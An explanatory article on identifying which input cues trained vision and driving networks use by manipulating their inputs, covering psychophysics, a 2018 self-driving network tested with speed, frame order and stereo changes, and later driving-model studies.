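# Finding which cues a trained vision network uses by manipulating its input

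## What it means for a network to use a cue

A vision network is a computer program that turns images into an answer, such as the name of an object or the angle at which to turn a steering wheel. An image enters the program as a grid of numbers, commonly three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. The numbers then pass through a series of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which feeds the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. Some networks take several images at once, such as the frames of a video or the left and right images used for stereo vision.

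Engineers start with random weights and run the network on a large set of examples with known answers, while a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because the error depends only on the answers, any feature of the images that goes along with the right answer can end up driving the output, whether or not the engineers had it in mind.

A cue is something in the input that carries information about the right answer. Consider an imaginary network that receives video from two cameras on a moving car and has to estimate how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing. As the gap closes, the image of the car ahead grows from frame to frame. Its stereo disparity, the shift in its position between the left and right images, also grows. The car's brake lights are often on. From a good score on test clips, we can tell that some mixture of these cues drives the output, but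 not which mixture. This matters because a network that depended on brake lights would fail behind a car with dead bulbs.

### Present, readable, used

The brake lights can be present as a cue, readable from the network's activations, or used by the network, and these are three separate claims. They are present as a cue if lit brake lights go with a closing gap in the clips, which anyone can check without the network. They are readable if someone could tell from the activations alone whether they were on. The network uses them if changing only the lights would change its output on clips of this kind. Neither presence nor readability implies use. If the network does use the lights, they must leave some trace in its activations, since the input can reach the output only through the activations. But use does not imply presence, because a network that learned to rely on the lights may still respond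 to them in clips where they no longer go with a closing gap.

An experiment by Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) shows how much the cues a network uses can differ from the cues present in its images. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how the experimenters added single pixels, or clouds of pixels, to photographs so that the pixels correlated with the object's category. Both the object and the added pixels were then cues to the category, but the networks learned to classify by the pixels, even when a person could hardly see the one pixel that mattered.

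Researchers test whether a cue can be read from a network's activations by training a decoder, a small second model that predicts the cue from them. Suppose that one unit's activation, *a*, rises as the car's image grows, that another's, *b*, rises when the brake lights come on, and that the network's output is 2*a* + 0*b*. A decoder could use *b* to predict perfectly whether the brake lights are on, yet the lights contribute nothing to the output. Such unused information may well be common, because layers pass on much of what enters them. Even in untrained networks, which cannot identify any image, activations often predict brain recordings fairly well, according to work by Truzzi and Cusack (2020) that Bowers and colleagues cite.

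Heat maps give more direct evidence of which cues a network uses, but they do not settle the question either. A heat map colours each pixel by how strongly the output depends on it. A common way to compute one is to take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in that pixel. If the map highlights the rear of the car ahead, the network could be using the brake lights, the growing outline or the changing disparity of the surface, because all three cues are in the same place. Speed is a relation between frames and disparity is a relation between the two images, so neither can be found in a single pixel. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes to one input. Where the output has levelled off, say at a probability of 0.999, it barely responds to such changes, even though removing a cue entirely might overturn it. Other heat maps are made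 by covering one patch of the image after another and recording how the output changes. This does manipulate the input, but it removes every cue in the patch at once.

### Four designs

To test for use, then, one has to change the cue and compare outputs. Write *f*(*x*) for the network's output on an input *x*, and *m*(*x*) for the same input after a manipulation *m*. The effect of the manipulation is the average change in output over a set of *n* inputs:

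effect(*m*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*m*(*x*ᵢ)) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

If the imaginary network estimates a closing speed of 5 metres per second on average, and 3.5 with the brake lights painted out, the effect is −1.5 metres per second. For a classifier, *f* can be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the effect is the change in accuracy.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel in the formula's average. If an edit raises the estimate by 2 on half of the clips and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the measured effect is zero, even though the output changed on every clip. Experimenters can guard against this by averaging the absolute change, or by grouping the clips by the direction in which the cue should push the output. The formula also measures the effect of *m*, which is the effect of the cue only to the extent that *m* changes the cue and nothing else.

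Most manipulations follow one of four designs. Removal takes a cue out of the input and leaves the others, as when someone paints lit lamps to look unlit. If performance drops to chance, the cue was necessary for this network to do the task on these inputs. If performance drops only partway, the cue contributed, and other cues account for the remaining performance. If performance does not drop, the cue was not necessary, but the network may still use it when it is present and rely on another cue when it is removed.

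Reversal keeps the cue but makes it signal the opposite. For example, playing a clip backwards turns a car that grows into one that shrinks. If the brake lights stay on, the clip becomes a cue conflict, an input in which two cues point to different answers. The output may then follow either cue or land somewhere between. Reversal allows a sharper prediction than removal does. An edit that merely damages the image should make the answers worse, but there is no particular reason it should turn them into their opposites, so an output that flips along with the cue is good evidence that the network uses it. A conflict also shows which of the two cues has more influence at the strengths they have in that input, but not whether that cue is necessary or would be enough alone.

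To test whether a cue is sufficient, an experimenter isolates it, so that as far as possible only that cue carries the answer. For example, a plain grey rectangle that grows against an empty background isolates growth. If the network still gives sensible estimates, growth is sufficient for that level of performance. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may need other cues as well, or the rectangle may be so unlike anything in its training that the output means little.

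A graded manipulation changes the cue in measured steps, for example growth of 1, 2 and 3 per cent per frame, so one can plot the output against cue strength. The slope of the plot is the cue weight, which is how much the output changes per unit of the cue when the other cues are held fixed. The plot can also show that a cue matters only within some range, which a single before-and-after comparison would not reveal.

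Necessity and sufficiency are independent. If growth and disparity can each support the task alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the network needs both together, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. This means no single experimental design gives a full account of the cues a network uses. Researchers who tested a 2018 self-driving network varied speed, frame order and stereo disparity in turn.

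### Motion in depth: a human model

Psychophysics, the study of how perception varies with measured changes in a stimulus, has long used these designs on people. One example is the perception of motion towards or away from the observer. When an object approaches, the disparity between its images in the two eyes changes over time, and the two images move at different velocities. Both cues come from the same motion but require different computations. The visual system can compare the two eyes' images first and then track the difference over time, or it can track the motion in each eye first and then compare. The cues nearly always occur together in natural viewing, so researchers cannot separate them by observing people in ordinary scenes.

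Allen, Haun and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Combination of the Binocular Cues to 3D Motion*, separated changing disparity from velocity differences between the eyes in a study of 81 people. Participants wore shutter glasses, which send a different image to each eye, and saw one field of random dots above the centre of the screen and another below it. One field approached for one second while the other receded, and participants then reported which had come nearer. One display contained both cues. In the changing-disparity display, the dots jumped to new positions at every screen refresh, so no individual dot's motion could be followed, but the disparity of the whole field changed steadily. In the velocity-difference display, each dot was black in one eye and white in the other, which makes it very hard to see depth from disparity.

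The measure was *d*′, an index of sensitivity that is zero for someone who guesses. It averaged 1.01 with changing disparity and 1.16 with velocity differences. Earlier work had already established that neither cue is strictly necessary, since people can judge motion in depth with one or the other gone. From that result alone one might suppose that people fall back on whichever cue is left and otherwise ignore it. The display with both cues told against this, because most participants did better with both than with either. If two cues are independent and an observer combines them as well as possible, the squares of the sensitivities add:

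*d*′(both)² = *d*′(disparity)² + *d*′(velocity)²

A person with average sensitivity to each cue should thus reach a sensitivity of about 1.54 when both cues are present. Across the 81 participants, predicted and observed sensitivities correlated at 0.75, and the ratio of the squared observed sensitivity to the squared predicted sensitivity clustered around 1. So people use both cues, though they can manage with only one.

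Several details of the experiment carry over to networks. The experiment involved only two cues, so removing one isolated the other, and a single display tested whether the first was necessary and the second sufficient. Photographs contain many cues, so removing a cue and isolating it require different experiments. Removal was also incomplete for disparity, which opposite contrast weakens but does not wholly eliminate, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that velocity differences suffice is therefore a little weaker than the evidence that disparity does.

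Difficulty also mattered, and the experimenters set the displays so that the average participant was right on about 75 per cent of trials. Removing a cue may not lower accuracy that is near 100 per cent, and it can hardly lower accuracy that is already near chance, which was 50 per cent. The first problem also arises for a network with almost perfect accuracy on a test set. Participants differed a great deal, and 21 of the 81 scored above chance on only one of the two single-cue displays. Neither cue is necessary for people in general, but one may be necessary for a given person under these conditions. Likewise, a result from one trained network applies only to that network until someone has tested others.

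### Controlled experiments or benchmark scores

Networks are easier to experiment on than people, yet much of the research that compares them with human vision has relied on benchmarks. This is the main complaint of Bowers and colleagues, whose example is Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. One of its data sets came from an experiment that presented objects as photographs and as line drawings, among other conditions, to find out what shape contributes. Brain-Score averages over all the conditions, so in the formula above, it pools *f*(*m*(*x*)) and *f*(*x*) instead of taking their difference.

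Bowers and colleagues also argue that a network can score highly while using the wrong cue. Dujmović and colleagues (2022) trained a network on photographs with planted patches of pixels and compared its activations with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. They tested whether pairs of images that were far apart in the network's activations were also far apart in the recordings. For some placements of the patches, the network that classified by patches matched the recordings as well as ordinarily trained networks did. Bowers and colleagues want severe tests instead, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo for tests that a false claim would very probably fail. A January 2026 blog post, Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, discusses this argument using an experiment on the relations between parts of an object. A network seemed to do as well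 as people until the experimenters kept the parts but swapped their relation, so that the part that had been above was now below. People changed their answers but the network did not, which suggests that it used only the parts.

The journal printed 29 commentaries with the article, and several address what a manipulation can show. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, some of whom built Brain-Score, object that hand-made stimuli cover almost none of the space of possible images, and that explanations tested only on such stimuli will not produce a theory of vision. They would rather turn the psychological findings into more benchmarks, and report that some networks already came within the range of human variation on one of them. Golan, Taylor and colleagues reject the opposition between benchmarks and experiments. They argue that experiments let researchers ask precise questions but depend on the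 designers' assumptions, while large sets of natural images are realistic but may not distinguish between explanations. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend high-capacity networks as a way to study cognition as a whole while still attending to single phenomena.

Other replies concern the cues themselves. Hermann, Nayebi and colleagues note that texture seems to be enough for good results on ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train many of these networks, whereas a machine that had to sit on a chair would need the chair's shape and position. On this view, the cues a network uses reflect its training task at least as much as its architecture. Anderson, Storrs and Fleming ask where hypotheses about cues will come from, and see value in letting a computer search for the images on which rival models disagree most. Their question is difficult for anyone who manipulates inputs, because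 an experimenter can only remove or reverse a cue that someone has thought of.

In their response, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks, and are surprised that few commentators addressed the distinction between experiments that manipulate a variable and studies that only predict. They are right on that narrow point. The dispute was about whether networks resemble human vision, but the same logic applies to anyone who only wants to know what a network does. A score on mixed inputs, however high, does not identify the cue behind it. The objection from DiCarlo and colleagues also applies. An effect measured on grey rectangles, or on clips played backwards, is evidence about ordinary driving only to the extent that the network treats those inputs like ordinary ones, which has to be argued separately.

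## A self-driving network tested with speed, frame order and stereo disparity

The self-driving network controlled a knee-high remote-controlled car. People drove the car by joystick on sidewalks, in parks, on a campus and on tracks, and recorded video from its two cameras along with their steering and throttle commands. The network learned to imitate those commands. Yellapragada, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Motion Selectivity of Neurons in Self-Driving Networks*, asked whether it had also learned to use optical flow, the pattern of direction and speed with which image points move between frames, although nobody had trained it to compute flow. Yellapragada's doctoral dissertation, *Insights and applications from data driven representation learning* (2021), describes the same experiments with some further detail.

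The network takes in ten frames of video from the left and right cameras. It predicts ten future values for steering and ten for throttle, the power sent to the motor. These values are spaced further apart in time than the frames, so they cover a longer period than the video. Most of the network follows SqueezeNet, a design with few weights.

The network could use several cues in the video to produce both outputs. The whole image slides sideways when the car turns, and image points move outwards from the centre when it drives straight ahead. The bend of a path is visible even in a single frame. Stereo disparity is larger for nearby objects than for distant ones.

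The experimenters first tried to find the cues by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes an image's pixels to raise one unit's activation. They ran it on an earlier network with four layers and two frames of input. The patterns it produced for the first layer suggested sensitivity to optical flow and stereo disparity, but this impression was hard to quantify, and the patterns for later layers were noisier. Yellapragada also points out that for a first-layer unit, the procedure only gives back the unit's own weights. The group therefore switched to manipulating the input, an approach modeled on psychophysics.

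### The clips and the manipulations

Yellapragada and colleagues sorted their clips by average steering and throttle. They kept only clips in which both commands stayed nearly constant, during the clip and afterwards, and in which the network predicted the later commands well. Each clip therefore contained one steady kind of flow, such as that of a constant left turn, which made the effects easier to see. But because the commands barely changed, a network could predict them accurately by continuing the current ones, so these clips cannot show what makes the network begin a turn or brake.

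The experimenters sped up clips by taking frames further apart in the original recording. They slowed clips down by interpolation, using software to estimate the images between recorded frames. In a steady clip, either change should alter the magnitude of the flow but not its directions. They expected slower clips to push both outputs towards zero and faster clips to push them away from it.

They also played clips backwards or put the frames in random order. They swapped the left and right stereo images or removed the disparity between them. They combined each of these with the changes in speed.

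When clips were sped up, the network's steering output went further left on left turns and further right on right turns, and its throttle output rose. Slowing the clips had the opposite effect. This is consistent with a network that uses optical flow, but also with one that uses some other cue that increases with speed.

Changing the frame order altered the network's steering predictions but hardly changed its throttle predictions. When a clip ran backwards, which never happened in training, the steering prediction changed sign, so a left turn produced a command to turn right. When the frames came in random order, steering fell to about zero, which means straight ahead. Speed still affected both outputs in reversed clips, but only throttle in shuffled ones. Changing the stereo disparity did not remove the effect of speed on either output.

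From this, Yellapragada and colleagues inferred that the network uses optical flow for steering and the variance of each pixel's brightness across the ten frames for throttle. They limit the claim about flow to sideways motion and explain the difference geometrically. Steering moves the whole image in one direction, whereas driving forward produces flow that points a different way in each part of the image. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so it can capture a uniform direction more easily.

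### One pixel under a moving ramp

The inference is easier to check on a single pixel. If a surface that gets steadily brighter from right to left slides to the right past the pixel, the pixel might have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in five successive frames. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 2, and the mean step from one frame to the next is +1. The table shows how each manipulation changes the variance, the mean step and the mean size of the steps regardless of sign. The last two columns give the findings for the driving network.

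| Clip | Pixel values | Variance | Mean step | Mean absolute step | Steering | Throttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | +1 | 1 | normal | normal |
| Double speed | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8 | +2 | 2 | more extreme | higher |
| Half speed | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | closer to zero | lower |
| Reversed | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | opposite sign | little change |
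| Shuffled | 2, 0, 4, 1, 3 | 2 | +0.25 | 2.75 | about zero | little change |
| Shuffled, double speed | 4, 0, 8, 2, 6 | 8 | +0.5 | 5.5 | no normal speed effect | higher |

The mean step behaves like steering in every row. In the shuffled clip it is +0.25 rather than zero, but other random orders give other values, and the average over all possible orders is exactly zero. Variance behaves like throttle in every row. It cannot depend on order, because it is equivalent to a comparison of every frame with every other frame:

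variance = (1/2*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²

where *x*ᵢ is the pixel's value in frame *i* and *n* is the number of frames. The mean absolute step fits neither output. It does not change sign when the clip runs backwards, as steering did. It also rises in the shuffled clip, to 2.75 in this order and to 2 on average over all orders, and throttle showed no such rise. The findings therefore count against a simple flicker detector, one that adds up the changes between neighbouring frames, as an explanation of throttle.

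One pixel is not enough to tell direction, however, because the same rightward motion would make the pixel darker if the surface got brighter from left to right. A network has to combine the change over time with the change across neighbouring pixels. When brightness rises by *g* from each pixel to the next one on its right, and the surface moves right by *v* pixels per frame, the pixel changes by −*gv* per frame. Dividing that change by −*g* gives the velocity. An optical flow filter performs some version of this comparison, so the 2018 inference is stronger than the claim that steering depends on the sign of a brightness change.

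### How far the inference holds

Damage to the input might explain why steering fell to about zero in shuffled clips. It is unlikely to explain why steering changed sign in reversed clips, which still contained all ten frames and the same bend in the path. Frame order therefore influenced steering more in the reversed clips than anything visible in a single frame.

But a network can depend on frame order without using optical flow. The mean step equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so it depends on only two frames. A network that compared the position of the scene in the first and last frames would pass the tests in the table as well as one that followed the motion throughout. Shuffling only the eight middle frames would help distinguish the two. At the end of the dissertation's discussion, Yellapragada writes that steering decisions depend on frame order,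 whereas the 2018 paper refers to optical flow filters. The dissertation's wording is closer to what the manipulations establish.

Independent work suggests that motion filters can arise in this way. *Your head is there to move you around* describes a network trained to predict its own movement through a simulated environment. The network's responses accounted well for recordings from the primate dorsal pathway, a part of the visual system that handles motion. This makes the flow interpretation more plausible, but it does not show what the model car's network does.

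For throttle, variance is only one of many possible cues that don't depend on frame order. The difference between a pixel's highest and lowest values is another, and it also grows with speed. Variance for the moving ramp equals (*gv*)²(*n*² − 1)/12, so doubling the contrast has the same effect on it as doubling the speed. Halving the contrast of the double-speed clip would therefore give the pixel the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 again. Throttle should then return to normal if the network uses variance, and stay high if the network estimates speed in a way that allows for contrast. Neither the paper nor the dissertation reports such a test.

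Interpolation is a possible source of error, since generated frames may contain blur or ghost images. Yellapragada writes that the altered clips had about the same spatial frequencies as the originals, meaning a similar balance of coarse and fine detail, but gives no measurements. However, both outputs also changed in the faster clips, which contain only recorded frames, so interpolation cannot explain the whole effect of speed.

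The two texts also differ on the order of the manipulations. In the 2018 account, the experimenters changed speed before frame order, while in the dissertation they changed frame order first. The order matters for slowed clips because interpolating after shuffling blends frames that were far apart. Slowing a pixel with the shuffled values 2, 0, 4, 1, 3 to half speed gives 2, 1, 0, 2, 4, with a variance of 1.76. Slowing the clip before shuffling gives a variance of 0.5. A throttle output that followed variance would drop in both cases, but much less under the dissertation's procedure. Both texts describe the results using lines fitted to scatter plots but give no slopes, so readers cannot check which prediction is closer.

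The stereo result shows that speed still changes the outputs when disparity is wrong or missing, but it doesn't rule out that disparity has an influence of its own. Suppose that throttle is 0.3 at normal speed and 0.5 at double speed, and that without disparity the values are 0.2 and 0.4. Doubling the speed adds 0.2 either way, yet removing disparity lowers both predictions by 0.1. Testing for such an influence requires comparing clips at the same speed with and without disparity. Yellapragada and colleagues say only that motion seemed more relevant than stereo for changes in the outputs, and suggest that stereo features are hard for convolutional networks to learn. The dissertation chapter leaves out the stereo results.

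### Throttle and the car's present speed

Yellapragada finds it puzzling that the two outputs behave so differently, since they have the same input and the same number of future values. Part of the reason is likely that steering has a direction and throttle mostly does not. A left turn and a right turn at the same speed produce equal variance, so only frame order can distinguish them in the pixel example. For throttle, the amount of motion is enough as long as the car rarely drives backwards in the training data.

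The network may link more motion with more throttle because speed and throttle go together in its training recordings, since a car soon stops without power. If the network could tell the current speed from the variance, it could do well in training by predicting that the car would continue at about the same speed and throttle. Using steady clips for the tests would strengthen this connection further.

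Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks in a driving simulator, giving them a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed as inputs. In the training data, a car that was standing still, for instance at a red light, almost always stayed still in the next moment. The networks came to link low speed with no acceleration and then had trouble starting again, which the paper calls the inertia problem. Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failed drive to this problem if the car had stood still, with no throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data.

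Training the same image-processing layers to predict the car's speed as well partly solved the problem. This encouraged the network to use visual cues to speed instead of relying on the number alone. In an unfamiliar, empty town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate was 90 per cent with this extra task and 66 per cent without it.

The model car's network could also have an inertia problem, even though it had no speed reading. *TransFuser* (2022) reports inertia in a system that drives from camera images and laser range measurements without speed input, and suggests an imbalance in the training data as a cause. Adding speed as an input sharply lowered the system's driving score.

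All of this is consistent with the claim about variance. The network would use variance in the video as its cue, and training would have rewarded this because speed and throttle are linked. Yellapragada comes close to this view in concluding that the throttle prediction does not depend on causality. The explanation remains a conjecture for this network, because no test in the paper or the dissertation held the motion constant while changing the reason for accelerating or braking, such as an obstacle ahead.

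### The hidden units

Yellapragada and colleagues also ran the speed test on units inside the network, though they describe this only briefly. They plotted each unit's average activation for altered clips against its average for normal clips, and looked for patterns like those of the two outputs. To find units that behaved like the throttle output, they used linear support vector machines, which find the best straight boundary between two groups of data points. The more cleanly such a boundary could separate a unit's responses to different clip speeds, the more throttle-like they considered the unit.

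Throttle-like behaviour was most common in the middle of the network, peaking in the fourth layer according to Yellapragada. Some units became more active as speed rose, and others became less active. The 2018 paper also mentions a distribution of steering-like units, but the dissertation shows results only for throttle and proposes analysing steering next.

These results show that clip speed can be read from many units, but they don't show that those units contribute to the throttle output. Testing that would require changing the units' activations and checking whether throttle changes.

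### Later tests of driving models

Since 2018, driving systems have often received the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate as numbers, together called its ego status. An experimenter can therefore change the current speed given to the network without changing the images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues did this with VAD, a network that plans the car's path for the next three seconds. They used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

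| Change to the input of VAD | Average distance error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed × 0.5 | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed × 1.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% |
| Speed × 0 | 6.16 m | 7.98% |

With blank images the network could no longer detect objects, but its planned path was on average only 9 centimetres worse. Halving the speed input and raising it by half produced equal errors, and setting it to zero produced about twice that error. This is what one would expect if the length of the planned path were proportional to the speed input.

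The comparison is somewhat biased against the images, because a blank image removes information while a wrong speed supplies false information. Comparing networks trained with different inputs is fairer. A version of VAD that Li and colleagues trained without ego status had an error of 1.25 metres with its cameras intact, while a small network trained with ego status and a driving command but no images had an error of 0.35 metres. Even a rule that always continued straight ahead at the current speed had an error of only 0.83 metres. Part of the reason is that the car drives straight in 73.9 per cent of nuScenes.

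The conclusion also depends on the output measure. With blank images, VAD's collision rate rose by more than half, and the rate at which its planned paths crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent. A network can thus seem to barely use its cameras when judged by average distance, even though it depends on them in the less common situations where they matter most.

He, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*. A vision-language-action model takes images and text and outputs a planned movement. Theirs received one front-camera image and a text description of the car's state over the previous three seconds. When they removed the image, the distance error on recorded drives rose by 7.1 per cent. In a simulator, where each action changes what the camera sees next, the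 safety score fell by 14.6 per cent. In one simulated run, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had the image but continued towards the car without it.

Other results are harder to explain. Reducing the image's resolution by 90 per cent lowered the safety score by 31.5 per cent, more than removing the image altogether did. Shuffling the model's internal image pieces in large blocks raised the score by 8 per cent. He and colleagues suggest that the shuffling made the model more cautious. If so, the safety score reflected a change in driving style as well as the loss of visual information. The model also drove poorly before any manipulation, colliding in 76.6 per cent of the scenarios with normal input.

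The finding that throttle does not depend on frame order has a close parallel in more recent models. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) showed five frames from nuScenes to models that process both images and text, and asked for the car's current speed and its speed three seconds later. They then shuffled the four earlier frames and kept the current one in place. They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and counts each of three speed classes equally, so guessing yields about 33 per cent. One of the models, Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned for the task, scored 72.4 per cent on future speed with ordered frames and 72.2 with shuffled ones. On current speed, it scored 89.5 and 86.4.

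Winter and colleagues take this as a sign that the models make little use of time. But shuffling leaves the variance across frames unchanged, as in the pixel example, so the result may only mean that the models make little use of frame order. Their own data support this narrower reading. Before fine-tuning, a decoder predicted the current speed class from Qwen3-VL's activations with a score of 61.3 per cent for one frame, 77.3 for five ordered frames and 76.5 when the earlier frames were shuffled. The extra frames helped a great deal, but their order hardly mattered. The activations may well contain information about motion in a form that does not depend on order.

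Future speed was also easy to predict from present speed. Assuming the car would keep its speed gave an average error of 4.1 km/h, while the best model without fine-tuning was off by 10.6 km/h, almost the same as giving one fixed answer every time. When Winter and colleagues put a false speed in the prompt, the median score of six models fell to 11 per cent for present speed and 19 per cent for future speed. Scores so far below guessing mean that the models followed the false number, much as the 2018 network's steering followed the reversed frames.

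A model that relies on a speed reading instead of its images may have failed to extract the visual information, or it may have the information and not use it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that earlier tests with ego status cannot distinguish these cases. For current speed, Winter and colleagues found evidence that models have the information but don't use it. Decoders estimated the speed from three models' activations to within 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' own answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h.

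Other recent tests change the reasons a model states for its actions. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models written rationales for incompatible actions in the same scene, such as emergency braking and strong acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either its images or the record of its own past motion. For one model, OpenREAD, the rationales affected the path once the images were removed, and more so when the motion record was also missing. A test that altered only the rationale would have missed this effect.

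Blanking every camera removes all visual cues together, so it doesn't show which objects in the scene affect the plan. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes removing from the image only the object that the model has named as relevant to its action. The record of the car's motion stays the same, and the model produces a new explanation and a new path. The paper reports the change in the path relative to the change that blank cameras cause in the same model, to account for how strongly each model responds to its cameras. A model that named a pedestrian as its reason to brake, but planned the same path with the pedestrian removed, would score near zero however much it depended on the rest of the image.

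## Changing speed and other features by degrees

Speed suits graded manipulation because an experimenter can set it to almost any value, and both outputs of the driving network rose and fell with it. However, any edit that changes the speed of a recorded clip also changes something else.

### Speeding up and slowing down a clip

For a network that takes ten frames at a time, an experimenter can double the speed by keeping only every other frame of the recording. The ten frames then span 18 of the original intervals instead of nine, so they cover twice as much road, perhaps including a bend that the normal clip never reached. Any change of speed that keeps the number of frames the same also changes how much of the scene goes by. If the network accepts clips of any length, the experimenter can keep the stretch of road the same instead, but then the clip gets shorter. The problem is smaller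 in steady clips like those used for the driving network, because the extra road looks much like the rest.

Two common ways to halve the speed of a video are to show each frame twice and to interpolate between frames. Repeating frames uses only real images but makes the motion jerky. A pixel with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 then has the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Its mean step falls from 1 to 0.5, but each step is either 0 or 1, so a network that compares neighbouring frames would receive a mixture of zero speed and full speed. Interpolation gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which is smooth, but it adds frames that no camera recorded.

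Removing every other frame doubles the apparent speed but leaves motion blur unchanged. A camera collects light for a short time in each frame, and anything that moves during that time leaves a streak. If the image moves 4 pixels per frame and the camera collects light for half of each interval, the streaks are 2 pixels long. After the edit, the image moves 8 pixels per frame but the streaks are still 2 pixels long, whereas a car actually driving twice as fast would have left 4-pixel streaks. For a network that uses streak length to judge speed, the edited clip is a cue conflict, and a weak response could mean that the unchanged streaks limited the change in output. Averaging neighbouring frames of a high-speed recording until the streaks have the right length avoids this problem.

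### The limit set by sampling

Speeding up a clip can even reverse the direction in which things seem to move, as with the wagon wheels in old films. The simplest case is a grating, a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. If the grating has *k* cycles per pixel and moves *v* pixels per frame, then *kv* cycles pass each pixel per frame. This is its temporal frequency. The brightness at position *x* in frame *t* is

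brightness = cos(2π(*kx* − *kvt*))

Frame numbers are whole numbers, so changing *kv* by 1 in either direction shifts the angle by a whole number of full turns and leaves every frame unchanged. A temporal frequency of 0.8 is therefore indistinguishable from one of −0.2. People and motion filters generally respond to the smaller of the possible shifts, so above 0.5 cycles per frame the grating appears to move backwards, an effect called aliasing. The example below uses a grating with *k* = 0.1, or one cycle every 10 pixels.

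| True speed (pixels per frame) | Cycles per frame | Smallest equivalent | Apparent speed (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 or −0.5 | no definite direction |
| 6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 4, backwards |
| 8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2, backwards |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | stationary |

This grating can therefore move safely at 4 pixels per frame, but at 8 pixels per frame it appears to move slowly in the wrong direction.

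Real scenes contain stripes and edges of many widths, and the fine ones reach the aliasing limit first as a clip speeds up. At 8 pixels per frame, only patterns with more than 16 pixels per cycle keep their direction. Coarse detail in a sped-up clip can therefore move forwards while fine detail seems to move backwards, and the network's output depends on which it uses. In the driving network, the faster clips pushed steering further in the original direction, so aliasing cannot have dominated there. Experimenters can check for aliasing by blurring away all detail finer than the limit in both the normal and fast clips, then repeating the test.

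### Response curves and thresholds

*Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) applies psychophysics to networks that recognise the same person in different camera images. It calls the plot from a graded manipulation an item response curve. An early example of graded manipulation for networks is *PsyPhy* (2016), a framework that tests visual recognition using three-dimensional computer models of objects. These models can be turned or resized a little at a time while the rest of the picture stays the same. RichardWebster and colleagues later extended the framework to face recognition. DeepMind's Psychlab set people and artificial agents the same visual tasks so that their curves could be compared.

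A threshold is the strength at which the curve reaches a chosen level, such as 75 per cent correct. Two networks can fail equally badly when a cue is gone and still have very different thresholds, because one fails at the slightest disturbance and the other only when the cue is almost gone.

A single strong manipulation can hide a lot about how a network responds to its input, as work on a model of the fly's visual system shows. The model has 45,669 cells of 65 types, with connections copied from the wiring of a real fly brain, and its makers trained it to estimate optical flow on an animated film. In *The (Butter)fly Dream*, Niimi (2026) asked whether the cells respond differently to real film clips and computer-generated continuations. All the continuations were easy to tell apart from the real clips, so Niimi built subtler alterations from the film's own frames.

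Niimi left the first five of each clip's 19 frames unchanged, divided the other 14 into seven pairs of neighbouring frames, and swapped the frames in one or more pairs. In a separate series, Niimi slowed the clip by replacing some of the 14 frames with copies of the frame before. Niimi then used a classifier to tell altered clips from real ones, based on four statistics of each cell type's response over time, such as its mean and how much it changed from step to step. Niimi measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen altered clip a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

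Niimi ran the same test on the untrained model and on the film's brightness, summarised in 65 components with the same four statistics. The brightness control shows how much a classifier can detect without a visual system. The values for the trained model are averages over 50 separately trained versions.

| Alteration | Trained model | Untrained model | Brightness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 pairs swapped | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
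| 3 pairs swapped | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 7 pairs swapped | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| All 14 frames shuffled | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 14 frames repeated | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 6 frames repeated | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 11 frames repeated | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Film frozen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

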